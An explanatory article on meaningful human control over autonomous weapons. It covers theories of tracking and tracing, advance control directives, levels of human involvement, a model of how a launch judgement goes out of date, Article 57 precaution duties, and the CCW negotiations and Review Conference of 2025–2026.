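A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this *tracking*, a term they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the circumstances were different. If children were at the target, it would have to detect them and hold its attack. It would also have to detect when no children were there, so a system that spares children only by luck does not meet the condition.

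A good record does not prove that a system passes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image-recognition software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a munition might hit 20 out of 20 radars in desert trials without anyone discovering that it ignores whatever is beside them.

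The relevant reasons can be those of people other than the operator. Designers could build a munition that will not attack within 500 metres of any hospital on its map, whatever the operator orders. The munition would then be responding to the reasons of the designers or of the lawmakers who required the feature.

#### Tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is called tracing because responsibility may trace back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink.

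The same person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one in this case meets the condition, even though no one intends misuse.

Commanders may find it hard to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. His list includes:

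- how its range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of weapons that people operate;
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place;
- whether the mission calls for closer supervision;
- whether the general's staff could deactivate it immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over;
- how well its operators are trained.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently assess all of this properly. They therefore reject Mark Roorda's argument that following NATO's existing targeting procedures keeps an autonomous weapon under control. But they agree with Roorda that someone can be in control without being close to the attack in space or time. Other writers, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

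#### Why a link satisfies neither condition by itself

A link lets a person influence a weapon, but tracking depends on whether that person's reasons would change the outcome. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the theory to vehicles, bases control mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows people's reasons and less on a causal connection between them. In Kabul, the crews had continuous video and full command of the aircraft, but the strike did not track the most important reason against it because the people who could have stopped it did not know about the children.

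A communication link does not give its operator an understanding of the weapon. The Patriot crews of 2003 sat beside their launchers, but nobody had trained them to expect the software's mistakes, so the people deciding whether to fire were not the people who understood the weapon.

A link still lets a commander give new instructions after launch, which advance limits do not allow. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people working with swarms of machines in emergencies, says a system should respond to, among other things, the "changing instructions of responsible humans". If a ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch, a munition without a link will continue an attack that its commander no longer wants.

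However, obeying instructions is not enough. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI agents in general, notes that a system can follow a person's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to serve their more distant ones. For example, a munition might destroy a radar exactly as ordered but also destroy a bus that the operator could not see.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can agree that tracking is necessary but disagree about which reasons count and how reliably a weapon must respond to them. The munition may meet the tracking condition if the relevant reason is to destroy radars and spare phone masts, but it fails if the reasons include sparing people in passing vehicles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the critics that existing robotic systems would not be under meaningful human control if they attacked unsupervised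 in unstructured surroundings.

An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both, and is clearly culpable for that reason.

### Advance control directives and human command

In a later chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for each deployment. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves.

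Devitt argues that constant human attention works badly for systems that act too fast, do too many things at once, or do almost nothing for long periods, like an underwater vehicle crossing deep ocean at a few knots. She therefore proposes that people deliberate before the mission, with expert advice and no time pressure, and write down what the system may do.

The people who write the directive would first have to work with the system in development, training and trials. Devitt suggests changing its speed in simulation. Commanders could slow down a fast system to review its decisions one at a time, or speed up a slow one so that the events of a long voyage came quickly enough to hold their attention. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

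Devitt's proposal allows contact when it is useful. She describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that does surveillance at sea. It sails by itself most of the time, but people operate it remotely when it has to avoid a collision or otherwise needs human oversight.

The comparison with medicine is weak in some respects. Patients make decisions about their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent. A doctor or relative usually interprets a care directive at the bedside and can notice when the patient's situation differs from the one it describes. Nobody can do this for a munition that is out of contact. Devitt claims only to offer a method. She does not say what legal limits or prohibitions a directive should contain, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough.

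Hepworth and colleagues base their version of "meaningful human command" on mission command and leave more to the machine. Devitt's directive sets out bounded actions for a range of scenarios, while in their version the machine chooses its own actions within the commander's intent. This could work better in situations that nobody thought to list, but only if the machine can interpret the intent correctly, which Hepworth and colleagues concede is harder in the uncertainty of battle. They also consider mutual trust, a main principle of mission command, inapplicable to machines, because a machine cannot return a commander's confidence.

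Hepworth and colleagues see reliance on a permanent, high-capacity link as a weakness, because an enemy can disrupt it. A machine with delegated authority can carry on without the link. This makes the machine more useful to the commander but does not show that the commander still controls whom it attacks.

Hepworth and colleagues object to meaningful human control partly because they define control differently. They define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, so a weapon out of contact is outside human control by definition. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, such a weapon could still be under control if people had prepared its use well enough, and command would be one way of exercising that control. But they also disagree about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues maintain that a chain of responsibility is always present, because people decide to deploy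 the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which well-meaning programmers and commanders form such a chain, but none of them meets the tracing condition.

### Control across a weapon's life

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute with an imagined strike. A Reaper drone equipped with AI detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and it prompts the operator to authorize an attack. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires with one second left and kills six non-combatants.

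The operator was in contact with the drone throughout. But a planner had already authorised it to strike in remote areas, and its designers had evidently made it attack if the operator did not answer. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, and she looks for opportunities for control in design, operational planning and the attack itself.

Designers, for instance, choose the software's structure and the operator's display. The display can present the same estimate as a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy or as a one-in-twenty chance that it is not, and an operator may react differently to each. Planners decide whether to use the weapon in a city or only at sea, in a desert or in a forest. Just Security adds that legal advisers should take part from the beginning, because otherwise technical choices will settle legal questions by default.

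Spreading control in this way carries the same risk as adding more people to watch a video feed. The designer, the planner and the operator may each assume that someone else has thought about the road beside the radar. Trabucco does not claim that the three stages together amount to meaningful human control. As a practical check, the tracing condition suggests asking for the name of one person who knows about the road and accepts responsibility for what happens on it.

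### How an earlier judgement goes out of date

Even the best-informed commander can't know who will be beside the target when the weapon strikes. Devitt considers a child who walks into a targeted building after launch. For most of history, she writes, people have accepted such deaths as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired had done their best with what they knew. That reasoning is easier to accept for a shell that is in the air for a minute than for a munition that circles for an hour, especially if the army could have bought a munition its crew could stop.

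A simple model shows how quickly a judgement can go out of date. Suppose that changes which would matter to the decision, such as the arrival of a bus, occur at an average rate of λ per minute. The chance of at least one such change within t minutes is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

The formula comes from dividing the period into very short intervals, each with the same small chance of a change. The chance that nothing changes in any of them is a product of many numbers slightly below 1, and it approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one change.

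If a relevant change occurs every 30 minutes on average, λ is 1/30 and the results are:

| Time since the judgement | Chance of at least one relevant change |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds (the munition's dive) | 1.4% |
| 1 minute (an artillery shell) | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 15% |
| 20 minutes | 49% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 9 hours (the Harpy NG's maximum) | Nearly 100% |

The model assumes that changes happen at a constant rate and independently of one another. Real changes often come together, as when a school lets out hundreds of children at once. The attack may also cause some changes, since a first explosion brings ambulances. The model also assumes that the original judgement was correct, and it counts a bus that arrives and leaves before the strike as a change. The result is therefore the chance that something relevant has happened since the decision, which would usually be higher than the chance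 that the weapon kills a civilian as a result.

#### Shorter limits

A time limit reduces t, the time between the judgement and the strike. A smaller area reduces λ, the rate of relevant changes, because there are fewer places where a change would matter. If a relevant change occurs every 30 minutes on average, a commander who wants to keep the chance of one below 5 per cent must limit t to about 92 seconds. If relevant changes occur only once a week, as they might in an empty part of the ocean, the same standard allows about 8.6 hours. A fixed time limit for all autonomous weapons would therefore be far too long in some places and needlessly short in others.

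#### Renewed contact

Renewed contact lets a person replace an old judgement with a new one as the scene changes. Suppose the munition strikes at a random moment in the hour after launch. Without contact, the chance that something relevant has changed since launch averages about 57 per cent. If the operator looks again every five minutes and updates the decision, the average chance of a change since the last look falls to about 8 per cent. A single look immediately before the dive reduces it to 1.4 per cent, the chance of a change during the dive itself.

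In this model, one well-timed look, when the munition is close to the target, is more useful than regular looks throughout the hour, and constant contact during the search adds little. But jamming is usually strongest near the target. If contact fails there, the loss-of-contact rule determines whether the munition may attack.

These figures also depend on the operator noticing every change. If the operator misses half of them, a single look after an hour leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one unnoticed change, compared with 86 per cent with no look.

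### Different human roles in different settings

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that no single rule can suit every weapon. They wrote the report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that favours limits on autonomous weapons. They think human control has to prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful attacks, ensure that someone is accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent.

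Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the view, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that commanders can exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Planning may be enough for some attacks on military objectives that people have already identified and mapped. It helps much less when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity. A state owes civilians a duty of care throughout the attack, but after launch nobody acting for the state can influence what happens. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this especially serious for loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified the launch may change quickly.

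They propose five levels of human involvement, adapted from a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Normally |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Normally |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Planned attacks on known objectives, or places without civilians, such as high seas and deserts |
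| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down rockets and shells |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not acceptable, unless limits of place and time are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets |

States would have to agree internationally on exceptions to the first two levels. Each exception would depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. Loitering, swarming and machine-learning-based decisions are reasons to keep to L1 or L2, because they make a weapon less predictable.

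The munition in the example loiters and attacks, so it belongs at L1 or L2. Supervisory control (L4) would not be enough, even over a perfect link. The crew would need contact when an operator chose the target and ordered the attack, but not during the whole search. For offensive weapons, then, Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for a more active human role than continuous supervision, though possibly for a much shorter time.

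#### How tight the limits would have to be

Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the exception at L5 with homing missiles. An operator may fire several at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the missiles may coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as L1 because a person chose those tanks as a group.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call the British Brimstone missile a borderline case when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out, and they would not make an exception for it. Brimstone cannot loiter, so the operator must already believe that there are valid targets in the box, or the missile will be wasted. But the missile still selects which vehicle in the box to attack.

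The Royal Air Force's experience with the Brimstone missile during the war in Afghanistan gives some support to the view that limiting a weapon's area in advance is not enough. An earlier Brimstone worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for that war. In 2007 the Royal Air Force, which already owned the missile, issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let people select targets with a laser.

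The scheme can still be too strict. Requiring a person to approve an attack on an unstaffed radar in an empty desert protects almost nobody, and an enemy could save the radar by jamming the request for approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini count the presence of people inside a target as relevant, but their suggested exceptions for offensive weapons go no further than L3.

### Where advance limits can replace monitoring

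On the open sea, advance limits come closest to replacing monitoring. Suppose a navy launches a munition against a warship's fire-control radar, with a 20-minute limit, in an area away from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. Merchant ships do not normally transmit that kind of signal. A vessel at 20 knots travels about 12 km in 20 minutes, so an aircraft that searches the area and a 12 km margin around it just before launch can rule out the arrival of any vessel travelling at that speed or slower. The navy could not do this in a strait full of ferries. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to approve the attack, because the warship has a crew.

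Military radars on land can also be suitable targets if they are on remote hilltops or inside large bases. A crew that knows where the radars are can exclude any near a public road. If the radars move, the crew cannot check their surroundings before launch, so someone needs to look before the weapon attacks.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that another way to maintain control is to change the surroundings so that difficult cases do not arise. Their example is a separate lane that keeps driverless cars away from other traffic. A navy can similarly warn ships to stay out of an area, but an attacker has no comparable way to clear an enemy town.

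In towns, conditions change too quickly for any practical advance limit to keep the operator's judgement up to date. If a relevant change occurs every minute on average, there is a 34 per cent chance of one during the 25-second dive alone. Even an operator who approves the attack at the last moment would therefore have to keep watching and be able to stop it. The attacker also has a legal duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful, and setting limits in advance cannot fulfil that duty. If the communication link is too poor for the operator to monitor and stop the attack, advance limits are not an adequate substitute, and the crew should use a different weapon or not attack.

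People are even less suitable as targets than objects in towns, because a person can stop being a lawful target within a second by surrendering or being wounded. Target profiles also miss things that most soldiers would notice at once. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* about a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan, who circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, but a weapon programmed to attack anyone reporting on their position might have. An age limit in the target profile would have saved her only if somebody had thought of it beforehand and the sensors could estimate her age.

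According to Devitt, the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people. Amoroso and Tamburrini would permit L3 in places without civilians. They mention a robotic sentry on the southern side of Korea's demilitarised zone, where a person would have to approve each attack after checking whether any target was wounded or surrendering.

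## What the law requires and what states accept

No treaty in force requires an attacker to keep a communication link to an autonomous weapon. Lawyers who think the law sometimes requires one rely on more general duties, most of them in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

### The duties that supervision serves

Article 57 obliges armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. It also contains more specific duties, which the crew in the earlier example would owe to the people on the bus:

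- to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- not to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate;
- to cancel an attack, or at least suspend it, once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a lawful one or that civilians would suffer excessive harm.

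The crew can perform the first three duties before launch, at least for a radar whose position they know. A link matters most for the duty to cancel, which continues after launch. The operator needs a picture to see the bus and a command channel to cancel the attack.

A bus beside the radar does not automatically make the attack unlawful. The crew has to weigh the likely deaths against the advantage of destroying the radar, and the ICRC points out that this advantage changes with the wider military situation. If the aim is to let a group of aircraft pass safely, destroying the radar may be worth a great deal while they are on their way but little once they have landed, and the likely deaths could then be excessive. The munition's camera cannot show this change, so the operator also needs contact with headquarters.

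Read literally, the words "becomes apparent" mean that an attacker who switches off the video can never breach the duty to cancel, because nothing becomes apparent when nobody is watching. The ICRC avoids this result by relying on the other duties. It argues that commanders must do everything feasible to obtain information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own.

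Lawyers also disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. If it begins when the munition picks out a radar and dives, the duty to cancel covers only the 25 seconds of the dive. The ICRC holds that it begins when a person activates the weapon, so the duty covers the whole search. That person then has to judge in advance whether every strike the munition might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops working. The ICRC thinks people can do this only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

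### Whether "feasible" requires a link

Several CCW protocols define feasible precautions as those that people can actually take in practice, given the situation they face at the time. That assessment covers military needs as well as humanitarian ones. Because military considerations count, an attacker does not have to take every physically possible precaution.

The answer depends on when one judges what was feasible. Once the enemy is jamming the munition, nobody can stop it, and a crew can't breach a duty by failing to do the impossible. But before launch, the crew may have had a munition with a better link available. If only the time after launch counted, attackers could escape the duty to cancel by choosing weapons that nobody can stop.

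The ICRC has become firmer on this point. In a March 2019 statement to the expert group, it accepted that autonomy "may render precautionary measures unfeasible" and asked states for their views (ICRC 2019). In its recent paper, it says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions, including those that another weapon would have made feasible. If the crew could reduce civilian harm by using a weapon that lets a person intervene, the law may require them to use it. The same reasoning applies to a choice between two autonomous weapons when a person can quickly deactivate only one of them.

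An example with invented numbers shows how hard the word "may" is to apply. A commander wants to destroy 80 radars, and one radar in ten has a bus beside it. Of 100 munitions without a link, 80 hit their targets, destroying 80 radars and hitting 8 buses. The commander could instead use munitions that destroy themselves if they lose contact, as 30 in every 100 do. Of the other 70, 56 would hit their targets, and about 6 of those targets would have a bus beside them. If the operators notice half of the buses and call off those attacks, 100 of these munitions destroy about 53 radars and hit about 3 buses. Destroying 80 radars would take about 150 of them and would hit about 4 buses.

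The linked munitions halve the number of buses hit, but the commander needs 50% more munitions. If there are 500 in the warehouse, it is hard to call using them infeasible. If there are only 100, and every surviving radar endangers aircrew, many officers would call it infeasible. Article 57 doesn't specify how many extra munitions an attacker must use to spare a bus.

What is feasible also changes with technology. Early versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile, which US forces first used in combat in 1991, could fly for more than an hour towards a fixed target, and nobody could recall them. Few lawyers thought this alone made them unlawful. A version with a two-way satellite link entered service in 2004. If an officer has both versions and fires the older one into a town, that decision is harder to justify than it was in 1991. With either version, though, a person has chosen the particular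 building, which nobody does when a munition searches for its own target.

Article 57 applies to people who plan and carry out attacks with the weapons they have, not to governments' decisions about which weapons to buy. Article 36 of the same protocol covers procurement and requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, states must repeat this review after a modification that alters how the weapon functions. A software update that made a munition continue its attacks after losing contact, instead of returning home, would surely require a new review, even if the aircraft and its radio were unchanged.

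### How the ICRC's position changed

In a March 2019 statement to the expert group, the ICRC came close to treating continuous communication as a legal requirement. It said that constant supervision of the weapon and the target area "may be required" to give the operator enough information to make the judgements the law demands. That supervision serves its purpose only if the operator also has enough time, and a physical or communication link, to change the attack's criteria or cancel it.

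In the same statement, the ICRC went further, saying that the practical effect of the duty to cancel is that weapons "must remain under human supervision" and must let the user cancel, suspend or modify an attack where feasible. It did not explain how this "must" fits with the earlier "may". Under its most precise test, using a weapon that does not allow cancellation would probably be unlawful if circumstances were reasonably likely to change enough to make the attack unlawful. A munition over an empty stretch of sea could pass that test without a communication link.

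The ICRC published its later position in October 2025 and has since revised the paper. The ICRC still wants users to be able to monitor their weapons and deactivate them in time, but where they cannot, it accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation, backed by self-deactivation. As the 1996 mine protocol defines these terms, self-destruction destroys the munition, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential part, such as a battery, has run out.

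| | Monitoring | Means of stopping the weapon | If nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, March 2019 | Constant supervision of weapon and target area "may be required" | A physical or communication link that allows cancellation | Use is probably unlawful if relevant changes are reasonably likely |
| ICRC, 2025–2026 | The design must allow it | Timely intervention and deactivation | Self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with backup self-deactivation |
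| Expert group's draft, December 2025 | Not mentioned | Timely deactivation | Self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation is enough |

Self-destruction can replace supervision only if it happens at the right moment. A munition that destroys itself when it loses contact will not dive at the bus a second time, but one that destroys itself when its 20 minutes are up can attack at any point until then. According to the ICRC, the backup ensures that the weapon stops functioning autonomously once it no longer serves the military purpose of the launch. This suggests that the mechanism takes effect at the end of the mission. If so, it protects people from abandoned weapons but not from a strike while the weapon is still searching.

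The ICRC relies mainly on its other proposed restrictions for protection during the search. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The rest could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, in places without civilians and within limits on time, area and scale. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the problem with other targets by describing a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Under these restrictions, the crew in the earlier example should not use the munition beside a public road, with or without a link.

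The ICRC moved further at the expert group's final session. Its representative agreed with several states that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). This source is an automatic transcript and calls for some caution, since the software writes "laws" for LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), but the meaning of this passage is clear enough.

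### The case that the law requires no link

Several governments read Article 57 as requiring reasonable foresight, which a commander can exercise before launch. The British representative pointed out that the article refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" military advantage. Singapore's representative said that the legal standard is what people could foresee, not perfect prediction.

Israel's representative took this argument furthest, saying that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. He objected even to wording that requires human beings to determine that a use will be lawful, because it might be read as requiring a new determination each time. In Israel's view, the text should focus on whether the outcome complies with the law and leave open how people achieve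 that. Canada took the milder position that people may act before or during an attack and exercise control directly or indirectly, depending on the circumstances.

Singapore also objected on practical grounds to Ireland's proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's representative thought this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. The air defence example shows that the law cannot sensibly demand a veto over every shot, but a crew may still be able to switch off the system between attacks, for instance when an airliner enters the area.

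Norway's representative replied that Ireland's wording did not require constant direct control. The representative argued that if the law requires a judgement at a certain point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. A judgement made before activation may sometimes be enough, but the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

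Pakistan's representative distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander who planned an attack diligently has shown care, even if the weapon then does something nobody can prevent. If the law required only care, that commander would have fulfilled the duty "whatever the system was capable of doing".

Norway's reading seems closer to the text of Article 57. The article includes a duty to cancel as well as duties that apply before launch, and the duty to cancel would have little effect if a good decision before launch were always enough. But Norway's reading does not establish a general duty to keep a communication link, because it makes the need for one depend on how likely the circumstances are to change. The ICRC's 2019 test leads to the same conclusion.

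The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol. The ICRC considers the duties part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, but governments disagree about how much of the detail is customary. Article 57 provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", while the ICRC's statement of the customary rule requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend it. An attacker who has lost contact with the weapon can more easily comply with the customary rule.

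### From the December draft to the agreed text

As of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS listed measures for states to ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control. Under measure D, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

A weapon could satisfy measure D if someone could deactivate it, if it disabled itself, or both. The measure mentions neither a communication link nor monitoring. A munition with no radio would comply if it destroyed itself after nine hours, and so would one with a stop button but no way for the operator to see what it was attacking.

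Other parts of the December draft dealt with the quality of supervision, but only as recommendations. They said states should provide understandable displays, train operators in what the weapon can and can't do, and prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". A state could therefore follow the advice on deactivation while making only a modest effort to ensure that operators used the stop button sensibly.

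#### What changed in 2026

Negotiators changed the order of the central phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel's representative said the old order encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon. Norway was sceptical of the change and said that "human judgement and control" was already a major concession. Pakistan preferred the old order because "control" without "human" directly before it might suggest that a machine could control itself.

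The text also became narrower in other ways. By July 2026, the list of measures no longer included the restriction to military objectives, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it in the stricter form of military objectives by nature. At the 3 September meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, the Chair said he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other issues because delegations could not agree on how binding its language should be. A reference to the law applicable in armed conflict, which the United States had suggested, also replaced the reference to international law in general.

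The Chair told a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus a few days earlier, on 4 September. According to his summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, the agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgement, an explanation of how people exercise them, and related measures. The summary does not mention a communication link or continuous supervision. Austria's representative complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

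A measure's letter does not reliably identify its subject, because the Chair renumbered the paragraphs several times and split one measure in two. In December, measure D concerned deactivation. By the last day, Türkiye's representative used "36D" for a clause that apparently concerned changes to a weapon's mission parameters. None of these public statements quotes the final clause on deactivation, so they do not establish whether it still contains "and/or". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

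#### Türkiye's understanding

A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record the conditions on which it could join the consensus. The United Nations published this statement only as an automatic transcript, although Türkiye asked for a written version on the treaty's website. In the transcript, its representative rejects any requirement of "constant direct human control" and says that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. Türkiye reads the word "must" in the text as reflecting only the obligations that each state already has.

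Türkiye's understanding does not bind other states, but the wording that Norway proposed, and that Pakistan was willing to consider, also stated that constant direct human control was not necessary. Norway and Pakistan held that people must still be able to act on a changed judgement when they are not in direct control, while Israel would have accepted measures that people had put in place before use.

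### A connected weapon that hardly anyone supervises

Suppose one operator has a working link to 40 munitions, glances at each screen now and then, and has never stopped an attack. Governments and campaigners have taken positions that lead to very different conclusions about these munitions.

France's early definition would have excluded weapons in continuous communication with their operators from the discussion. In a paper for the 2016 meeting in Geneva, France described lethal autonomous weapons as having no human supervision at all, with "absolutely no link" for communication or control between the weapon and the military chain of command. On a literal reading, even a radio beacon that reported the weapon's position would take it outside the definition. France later moved away from this strict test, and in 2022 it joined several European states in proposing a ban on weapons that operate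 completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, with rules for other autonomous weapons.

China's 2018 position paper listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, including the impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started. The 40 munitions do not meet this criterion because the operator can stop them, even if that rarely happens. In 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have all five characteristics, and acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time. A munition that its operator can stop until an enemy jams it fits neither description, because the operator can stop it at first but not after the jamming.

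The United Kingdom's test is whether human involvement suits the context. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence, allows this involvement to be either real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. The ministry warned that real-time supervision could sometimes constrain performance unnecessarily. Under this test, the munitions could be acceptable even with nobody watching if the limits were tight enough, so the operator's carelessness would not settle the matter. The open link would be a poor substitute for tight limits.

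The United States made one of the clearest objections to relying on a communication link. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, if they only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommended. Early advocates of meaningful human control had made almost the same point about a fire button, but to argue for a more demanding kind of control. The United States instead argued that "judgement" was a better standard than "control".

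Under the American standard, the operator's inattention is unacceptable, but nobody necessarily has to pay attention during the attack. The United States holds that people can also exercise judgement through automation. According to Pakistan's representative, the United States proposed in September 2026 that people give effect to their judgement through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. The 40 munitions could meet that standard if a commander had judged the attack properly in advance. Russia's representative told the preparatory meeting that human control was important, but that each state should decide on its specific forms and methods.

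Human Rights Watch would treat the 40 munitions as if they had no supervisor. Its 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was formally on the loop but supervised it so little that the weapon was in effect out of the loop. This definition directly addresses nominal supervision, but someone must still decide how little supervision is too little, and an inspector would need records of operators' behavior as well as the weapon's technical specifications.

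Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, asked the expert group to characterise autonomous weapons broadly so that rules on meaningful human control would have a wide scope. Its 2019 treaty outline listed components that can contribute to such control, including a system that passes relevant information to the operator, a person's ability to intervene after activation, the operator's understanding of the weapon, enough time to deliberate, and limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. A communication link would help with the first two, but the coalition did not regard any single component as sufficient.

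Some governments raised the same concern in September 2026. Bangladesh's representative warned that indirect control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria's did not want the wording to permit nominal involvement. The agreed characterisation at least keeps the 40 munitions within the discussion, because it depends on what a weapon can do, whether or not a link is open. It will be harder to write a rule that distinguishes a conscientious supervisor from one who merely has a connection.

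### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW member states hold a review conference every five years, and at the one in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 they had to decide what to do with the expert group's text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

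Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement.

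Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". The conference agreed instead that the expert group would "develop" an instrument over the next two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the group can recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

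The decision leaves states free to add a requirement for monitoring or a communication link, but adding one would need the consent of governments that tried in September to avoid anything that looked like one. If the group produces a binding protocol, it will apply only to states that join it, as the CCW's existing protocols do.
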